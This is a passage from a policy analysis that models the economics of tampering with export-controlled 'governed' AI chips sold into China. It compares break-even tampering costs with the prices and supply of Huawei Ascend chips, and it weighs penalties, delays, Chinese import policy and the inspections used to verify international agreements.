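For a governed chip, the gain per theft corresponds to the saving on each chip. Suppose each B300 that a company tampers with has a 1-in-10,000 chance of exposing the method (an invented figure). Ignoring any punishment, the company can expect to use the method on about 10,000 chips, which makes it worth about $840 million for decode. If the method cost $1 billion to develop, the company would lose money. Halving the risk of exposure would raise the method's value to almost $1.7 billion and make it profitable.

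Fixing a flaw may come too late for chips that already run without their limits, but it can protect the others. CNAS proposes a security module that would block a chip from operating until its owner installed the latest security updates. This works for software flaws, but the maker may have to wait for the next version of the chip to fix a flaw in the circuitry.

Schechter and Smith also consider a thief who automates the theft and hits many targets before anyone repairs the flaw. A large buyer who could quickly tamper with a whole shipment would be in a similar position, and later repairs would protect very few of the chips. A method that takes days of skilled work on each chip gives the maker more time to respond.

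The punishment term could matter to a company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia. Suppose it plans to buy another 10,000 governed B300s for permitted work and expects to save $84,000 on each compared with Huawei's chips. Being caught and cut off would cost it $840 million, so a 10% chance of that adds $84 million to the cost of tampering. That is $84,000 per chip if the company tampers with 1,000 chips, which is enough by itself to remove the incentive, but only $840 per chip if it tampers with 100,000.

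### Chips a company already owns

Once a company owns a governed chip, it can't recover the purchase price by deciding not to tamper. It does give up whatever else it could have done with the chip. In the formula, p is therefore replaced by the chip's resale value or the value of its permitted use, whichever is higher:

> break-even for an owned chip = s × S − (resale value or value of permitted use)

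The next table applies this to three B300s. The first can't run because it has lost its licence, and it has no legal buyer. The second also can't run, but its owner could sell it for $20,000 (an invented price) to someone who could use it legally. The third is allowed to run language models for users but not to train them, and its owner wants to train models on it.

| B300 already owned | Value given up | S | Break-even, s = 1 | Break-even, s = 0.5 |
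|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked, no legal buyer | $0 | $124,000 | $124,000 | $62,000 |
| Locked, can be resold | $20,000 | $124,000 | $104,000 | $42,000 |
| Inference allowed, training blocked | $124,000 | $180,000 | $56,000 | below zero |

A locked chip that no one can legally buy needs the most tamper resistance, because its owner risks only the cost of the attempt. That owner would pay $40,000 more to tamper with the chip than someone who still had to buy it. A regulator who remotely disables diverted chips should expect their owners to try harder to unlock them than ordinary customers would. Offering to buy the chips back would weaken the owners' incentive to tamper, but it would also guarantee smugglers a minimum price.

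The third chip is the easiest to protect, provided its owner has enough permitted work to keep it busy. In the table, that work is worth $124,000, which is what it would cost to have Chinese chips do it instead. If the owner has no use for inference, they give up only the chip's resale price by tampering, so the incentive to tamper is much stronger. Limits that allow most commercial work therefore need less tamper resistance than a complete lock.

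The incentive to tamper also falls as a chip ages. A locked B300 with half its working life left can replace only about half as much Chinese compute, so the break-even cost falls from $124,000 to about $62,000. Tampering with a chip that only reports its location adds no compute, so it is worth only as much as the penalty it avoids.

### "Cost to break" in security economics

Security researchers have long measured protection by what it costs to defeat. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. The idea comes from cryptography, where researchers estimate how much an attacker with the cheapest tools and best known techniques would have to spend. Schechter proposed that companies use it to compare the security of ordinary software.

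Schechter gives the example of a system that costs at least $1,000 to break and protects something worth $100. A thief who wants money should leave it alone unless, as a footnote adds, the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. The F/N term in the break-even formula accounts for the same spreading of cost.

The main difference is that Schechter's thief gains the full value of whatever the system protects, while someone who tampers with a B300 gains only what they would otherwise have spent on Chinese chips, however valuable the AI model they plan to run. A company that expects to earn $1 million from a chip's output still shouldn't pay more than $84,000 to tamper with it if it can buy the same compute from Huawei.

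Schechter also proposed using rewards to measure the cost to break. If a company pays for every reported flaw, repairs each one and eventually receives no more reports, finding another probably costs at least as much as the reward. The security company RSA offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys in its encryption system. CNAS has suggested a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips.

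A prize for defeating governed chips would provide useful evidence, but not much if the prize were modest. If nobody claimed $200,000, that would suggest only that F is higher than $200,000, or $2 per chip for a buyer with 100,000 chips. A buyer on DeepSeek's scale might pay billions for a working method, far more than any likely prize. Organisers could also estimate t and s by asking entrants to defeat 20 chips instead of one and recording the time, equipment and ruined chips per success.

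### The budgets that hardware proposals assume

Proposals for governed chips usually describe attackers by their resources, not by what they stand to gain. O'Gara and colleagues call a chip tamper-resistant if tampering would cost more than some relevant attackers can afford, and tamper-proof if it would cost more than any of them can afford. CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial one, they spend heavily and don't care about being discovered.

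None of these definitions includes a dollar amount. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* quotes guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, that protections should make modifications "more difficult, time-consuming, and expensive", but the guidance sets no target. Ansari's more specific rule is that circumventing the limits should cost companies and other non-state attackers more than complying with them. That rule suits an owner who can choose between permitted and forbidden work. For a company that hasn't bought its chips yet and needs unrestricted compute, the price of Huawei's chips is the better comparison.

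The main attacker in Petrie's threat model is a well-funded secret project, for example one with $1 billion, and the aim is to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips. If the project spent the full $1 billion on tampering with 10,000 chips, it could spend $100,000 per chip. If it also had to buy 10,000 B300s at $40,000 each, it would have $600 million left for tampering, or $60,000 per chip.

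These amounts are close to what a buyer who only compares costs would pay. At $84,000 per chip, a buyer of 10,000 B300s for decode could justify spending $840 million on tampering, or $1.3 billion once servers and electricity are included. Petrie's assumption is therefore reasonable even for an ordinary commercial buyer of that size. For 100,000 chips, the same buyer could justify $8.4 billion, and a $1 billion threat model would be too optimistic.

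For a governed H200, the assumption is very cautious. A buyer of 10,000 chips would gain only about $100 million from tampering before the duty, and $36 million after it. If the United States allowed only H200-class governed chips into China, moderate protection would deter most buyers who compare costs for inference. Allowing B300s would raise the requirement per chip about eightfold, or more than twentyfold if the duty applied only to the H200.

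It is not known whether real protections can reach these levels. *The role of cost in the integration of security features*, a 2013–14 student essay by Anagnostopoulos, concludes that developing an attack on a smart-card chip costs about as much as developing the chip, but smart-card chips are far simpler than AI accelerators. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* aims to make tampering so expensive per device that it isn't worthwhile, which is the condition this formula describes. But it leaves open whether states can already defeat the best existing enclosures and, if so, how much tampering with each additional device would cost them. Until someone measures that cost on a working governed chip, there is no firm figure to compare with the $84,000.

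## When does the limit fail?

The limit fails when a buyer can't get enough Chinese chips at the going price. The break-even tampering cost of $84,000 for a governed B300 assumes that a company can always buy more Ascend 950DTs for about $37,300 each. If it can't, the most it would pay to tamper depends on what the compute is worth to it, which could be several times $84,000. The limit is also a poor guide for very large training runs, for buyers outside China, and for chips meant to verify an agreement between governments.

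### Too few Ascends

The table shows how many Ascends Chinese companies would need in place of 100,000 governed B300s, and compares that number with the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026.

| What the buyers want to match | 950DTs needed | Share of 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 200,000 | 63% |
| Measured prefill | 300,000 | 94% |
| Measured decode | 330,000 | 103% |
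| FP4 arithmetic on paper | 675,000 | 211% |

Other customers have already claimed much of this output. DeepSeek's plans alone would use at least half of it, and their timing depends on how many chips Huawei can make, according to TechNode (2026). The rest could replace only about 48,000 B300s for decode.

Most buyers are much smaller than this. A company that wants to replace 1,000 B300s for decode needs 3,300 Ascends, or 1% of the year's output. Buyers who need arithmetic can also use the 950PR, which has the same FP4 rating as the 950DT. The 675,000 chips in the last row would be 90% of the 950PRs that Huawei planned to make this year. Other Chinese designers may add to the supply. An employee of Biren, one such designer, told Global Times that leading customers were testing its BR20X chip and that it performed as well as an H200, but gave no production figures.

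The shortage should ease for decode if Chinese memory makers expand as planned. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei can make with domestic high-bandwidth memory will have as much total bandwidth as 2.8 million H100s in 2028, up from 0.3 million in 2026. The 2028 total would match the bandwidth of about 1.2 million B300s. Until then, the $84,000 limit is reasonable for a small buyer who can wait for delivery, but too low if several large companies want to replace foreign chips at the same time.

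### What is a working chip worth?

A buyer who can't get Ascends will still not pay more for a chip than it expects to gain from using it. The break-even formula therefore needs one change:

> break-even tampering cost = s × (the smaller of S and V) − p

As before, s is the share of chips that survive tampering, S is the substitution cost and p is the price of the governed chip. V is what a working chip is worth to the buyer after all costs except the chip and the tampering. S sets the limit when Ascends are plentiful and the buyer would be willing to pay for them. V sets it when Ascends run out, or when V is lower than S. For example, if a B300's work is worth only $70,000 to a company, it would never spend $124,000 on Ascends, and it would tamper only if tampering cost less than $30,000.

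DeepSeek's hourly revenue figures give a rough idea of V. TecnoAndroid reports about €15 for a 950DT and €41 for a Blackwell-class card, while World Journal, citing Deutsche Bank, reports $17.60 and $47.50. At $47.50 an hour around the clock, a Blackwell card would bring in about $1.66 million over four years. If all of that were profit, tampering could be worthwhile at 19 times the $84,000 limit.

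Most of this revenue would not be profit. The figures cover only two hours and assume that the cards run at 80% of their capacity. Chips bring in less at night or when a company has too few customers. The figures could also be too low for those two hours, which fell in DeepSeek's peak period, because the company used off-peak prices that are half as high (大G看科技, 2026, *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*). At peak prices, the 950DT would have brought in 235.8 yuan an hour, or about $35.

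Much of the revenue also depends on DeepSeek's software and models. DeepSeek charges 1 yuan per million tokens for new input and 0.02 yuan for input it has already processed. By 大G看科技's calculation, a 950DT processing prompts at full load would earn 158.8 yuan an hour if 97.2% of the input is repeated, but 93.7 yuan if all of it is new. A company that can't store and reuse earlier results as well as DeepSeek would earn up to 41% less from this work.

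Costs also vary between companies. Deutsche Bank estimates a gross margin of about 80% for DeepSeek on the 950DT, and about 30% for its Chinese competitors Zhipu and MiniMax. The 80% margin implies costs of about $3.50 an hour, about twice the $1.64 an hour for the chip, server, building and electricity in the middle substitution scenario, so it may include other costs of running the service. Gross margin normally excludes the cost of research and training new models, which companies also have to pay for from their revenue.

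DeepSeek has published flattering figures before. In early 2025 it reported theoretical revenue of $562,027 a day against $87,072 in computing costs, according to Capital Brief. It said its actual revenue was "substantially lower" because it gave away web and app access and charged less off-peak.

The next table shows how far $1.66 million falls under less favourable assumptions. All the reductions are invented except the last, which uses the earlier estimates for servers, buildings and electricity.

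| Assumption | What remains over four years |
|---|---|
| Reported revenue, around the clock | $1,664,000 |
| The chip runs at 40% of capacity, not 80% | $832,000 |
| Prices per token halve every year | $390,000 |
| Half the revenue pays for staff and model development | $195,000 |
| Server, building and electricity | $173,000 |

A V of $173,000 gives a break-even cost of $133,000, about 60% above the limit Ascends set for decode. Unofficial prices suggest that some buyers value the chips more highly. In October, sellers in mainland China were asking about $375,000 per Blackwell chip, assuming eight to a server. A buyer willing to pay that much could spend up to $335,000 on tampering with a governed B300 bought for $40,000. But an asking price doesn't prove that anyone paid it, and a few desperate buyers can support a price most companies would refuse. For a large buyer with no access to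 Ascends, $130,000 to $340,000 per chip is a more plausible range than $1.6 million.

### The price of the next chip

A company can buy Ascends until they become too expensive or run out, then tamper with governed chips to get the rest of its compute. Whether it tampers therefore depends on the price of the next Ascend, not the average price.

Suppose a company wants as much decode capacity as 10,000 B300s. Huawei will sell it about 13,000 Ascend 950DTs at $37,300 each, enough to replace 4,000 B300s. To get more, the company would have to pay other customers a hypothetical $60,000 per chip for their places in the queue. Replacing each of the remaining 6,000 B300s would cost $200,000, so the break-even cost of tampering with them would be $160,000 per chip. If tampering cost $100,000 per chip, the company would buy all the Ascends Huawei would sell it and tamper with 6,000 B300s.

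A company that uses both routes has to spread the one-off attack cost over fewer tampered chips. If that cost is $500 million, it comes to $50,000 per chip for 10,000 chips but $83,000 per chip for 6,000. A design that is expensive to defeat the first time therefore works better when the company can get at least some Ascends.

The price of Ascends also depends on how secure governed chips are. If tampering became impossible, companies that had planned to tamper would order Ascends instead and drive up the price. The next governed chip design would then have to withstand buyers with more reason to tamper. A limit calculated from today's Ascend price is most reliable when governed chips make up a small part of the market.

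Smuggled or rented foreign chips could lower the limit if they cost less than the next Ascend, but October's street prices and the November rule leave few large buyers that option. The rule also covers access through intermediaries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### Training runs without a fixed ratio

The substitution cost assumes that if 3.3 Ascends replace one B300, then 330,000 Ascends replace 100,000 B300s. This is reasonable for inference, because a company can divide its users among many separate groups of chips. In a training run, the chips have to keep exchanging results, so the ratio may change with the size of the run.

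According to Epoch AI, Huawei's largest new system has 8,192 chips in eight pods of 1,024, and each pod has 16 cabinets of 64 chips. Each chip can send 1 terabyte per second into the network, but data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed.

Nvidia's chips face a similar problem in large runs, because the speed available to each chip falls from 900 to 100 gigabytes per second once data leaves the rack. Huawei's larger system could even be an advantage if software keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well the whole system performs.

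If Huawei's chips do lose more useful output than Nvidia's in larger runs, the cost rises quickly. Suppose 6.4 Ascend 950DTs replace each B300 in a run with 1,000 B300s, and the Ascends lose another 10% of their useful output relative to Nvidia's chips with every fourfold increase in size (an invented rate). In a run with 64,000 B300s, it would take 8.8 Ascends to replace each B300, or about 560,000 in total. The break-even cost would rise from about $200,000 to $287,000 per B300, if Huawei could supply that many chips.

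Beijing's import policy suggests that officials also see training as harder to move to Chinese chips than inference. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report in The Information cited by CNA. Approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. Deutsche Bank likewise concludes that training large models from scratch still requires foreign compute.

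An H200 without built-in limits can also substitute for a governed B300. It takes 2.3 H200s to match one B300's 16-bit rating, and they cost about $61,000 before the 25% duty. A developer who could buy H200s freely would pay only about $21,000 to tamper with a B300, far less than the $140,000 in the middle scenario for training on Ascends. But Nvidia no longer ships H200s to China under licence and has left them out of its sales forecast, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

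DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model on the Ascend 950, which would test whether developers still need foreign chips. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, calls training a new generation of models on Ascends much harder than running finished ones. If DeepSeek succeeds, the cost of substituting Ascends for foreign chips in training can at least be measured as a ratio. Until then, a governed chip that blocks large training runs needs enough tamper resistance to deter a developer who may have no Chinese alternative. Few companies attempt runs of this size, which should make them easier to monitor and penalise than thousands of smaller buyers.

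### A year's wait

If a company could get tampered chips sooner than its 950DTs, it would also gain the profit from using them in the meantime. That profit belongs in the substitution cost:

> cost of delay = profit per month × (months until the Ascends arrive − months until the tampered chips work)

Suppose one B300's worth of compute earns $5,000 a month in profit before the cost of the chip. This invented figure is about a seventh of the revenue that DeepSeek's data imply for a Blackwell card running continuously. The Ascends arrive after 12 months.

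| Months until tampered chips work | Cost of delay | Break-even tampering cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | $144,000 |
| 9 | $15,000 | $99,000 |
| 12 | $0 | $84,000 |
| 18 | −$30,000 | $54,000 |

If the company already has a working tampering method, the wait for Ascends raises the break-even cost by more than two-thirds. If it needs 18 months to develop one, it would get its Ascends six months before its first tampered chip. A designer can therefore deter this company partly by making an attack slow to develop, even if the attack isn't very expensive.

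The break-even cost also depends on the price at delivery. If Huawei let the company pay next year's price, and that price were 30% lower, the chips to replace one B300 would cost $87,000 instead of $124,000. The break-even cost in the first row would then fall to about $107,000. Huawei has been raising its prices, so few buyers would count on a price cut.

### Beijing's preference for Chinese chips

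Chinese companies may be unable to choose the cheapest route. Beijing has reportedly approved some chip imports only for companies that buy enough domestic chips, at a ratio of 70 to 30, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo by Tang and Tran (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Officials have also reportedly cautioned companies against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary. By the time Nvidia stopped shipping, several major internet companies had each received only about 10,000 H200s. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, August 2026) reported that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

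These rules weaken the demand for tampering. Suppose a company has $1 billion to spend on chips and the ratio applies to spending. It can buy at most 7,500 governed B300s, compared with 25,000 without the rules. A one-off attack cost of $500 million would then be $67,000 per chip instead of $20,000.

Built-in limits could lead Beijing to restrict foreign chips further. Tang and Tran argue that tighter monitoring and compliance conditions raise a country's counterintelligence concerns and give it more reason to rely on its own chips. A chip that reports its location to an American company or regulator would presumably raise the same concerns. If Beijing banned such chips, few companies in China would have any to tamper with, but the rest would do all their work on chips without limits.

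The preference for domestic chips could also increase tampering. Rules that force companies to buy Ascends lengthen the queue and raise the price of the next Ascend, which makes tampering more attractive to anyone who still has access to foreign chips. A government that wanted more compute could pay to develop an attack and share the method with several companies. Each company would then pay only the cost per chip, so it wouldn't need to be large enough to develop the method alone. If that cost were $20,000, tampering with a B300 for decode would save the company $64,000.

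Beijing's pressure against foreign chips is a weak reason to build less tamper resistance. Beijing has already allowed exceptions for training, where companies most want foreign chips, and it could allow more if Huawei fell behind on deliveries. World Journal reports that JPMorgan expects Chinese chips to meet about 80% of the country's AI infrastructure needs in 2028, up from about 40% in 2025. Even then, foreign chips would supply about a fifth of a much larger market.

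### Buyers outside China

A buyer in another country may be unable to switch to Ascends at any price. Huawei's Xu Zhijun said the company had no plans to export AI chips in large quantities because demand in China exceeded supply. Some countries with urgent needs could receive limited quantities, according to Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site. For other foreign buyers, V sets the limit.

Foreign customers can still buy some of the Ascends' output. In November, Huawei and several partners opened a 950DT cluster in the southern city of Shantou for customers abroad, according to ServerNews, which cites the South China Morning Post. Users send data to the cluster over undersea cables and receive the answers. This could replace a governed chip for inference if the customer is willing to send its data to China, but it doesn't give the customer a chip for training its own model. The project's entire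 budget of 1 billion yuan would also buy only about 4,000 chips at September's price, enough to replace 1,200 B300s for decode.

Many foreign owners will have no reason to tamper. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia whose chips have permission to run there loses nothing by leaving the limits in place. That changes if the owner wants to sell the chips to a buyer in China or rent them to a Chinese company. The November rule can require a new authorisation for chips already installed abroad when their use changes. If those chips had built-in operating licences, an owner who took on a large Chinese customer without permission could find them locked. The owner would then compare the cost of tampering with the lost rent, and the price of Ascends would matter only if the Chinese customer could get them instead.

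Penalties should deter these owners more than they deter a company in China. The United States can cut off their supply of chips, and local authorities may cooperate with inspections. A regulator could therefore accept a lower tampering cost in such countries, provided it can find and inspect the chips.

### Denying compute and verifying an agreement

The break-even formula suits a mechanism meant to deny compute. If a government sells 100,000 governed chips and buyers unlock 5,000 of them, the mechanism still limits the other 95%. Making unlocking too expensive for most buyers may therefore be enough.

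Denial can also rely on other controls. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms will defeat controls that focus only on chips. It recommends combining compute thresholds, restrictions on the use of AI models, and checks on cloud customers, because they are harder to evade all at once. But more efficient algorithms don't necessarily change the break-even cost. If a new algorithm doubles the output of both the B300 and the 950DT, replacing one B300 still takes the same number of 950DTs.

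A location check for enforcing export controls may need even less protection. Participants in Tang and Tran's working group saw it as a way to decide which chips to investigate first, since it can flag those that stop reporting or appear in an unexpected country. Early versions locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles. If a smuggler defeats the check on some chips, reports from the others still help investigators narrow their search.

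The limit does not apply when chips are used to verify an agreement. Suppose two governments agree to restrict large training runs and use reports from their chips to prove compliance. A government that cheats gains secrecy as well as compute, and the other side may keep complying because it doesn't know about the cheating. The price of an Ascend doesn't cap the value of that advantage, so a government might spend far more than $84,000 per chip to run a secret project on chips that appear to obey the rules.

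Five thousand altered chips could also be much more serious under an agreement than under an export control. If they were enough for a forbidden training run, the agreement would have failed even though 95% of the chips were reporting accurately. The agreement would also have to cover Chinese chips, because a government could otherwise move the secret project to Ascends without tampering with any chips.

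Inspections can reduce how much tamper resistance verification requires. If 5,000 of 100,000 chips have been altered and all 5,000 show visible traces, an inspector who examines 60 chips at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95^60). If only a tenth of the altered chips show traces, the chance falls to 26%. When chips are inspected, it therefore matters most that tampering leaves visible traces. Without inspections, the chip itself has to withstand a government that may be willing to spend billions of dollars to defeat it.
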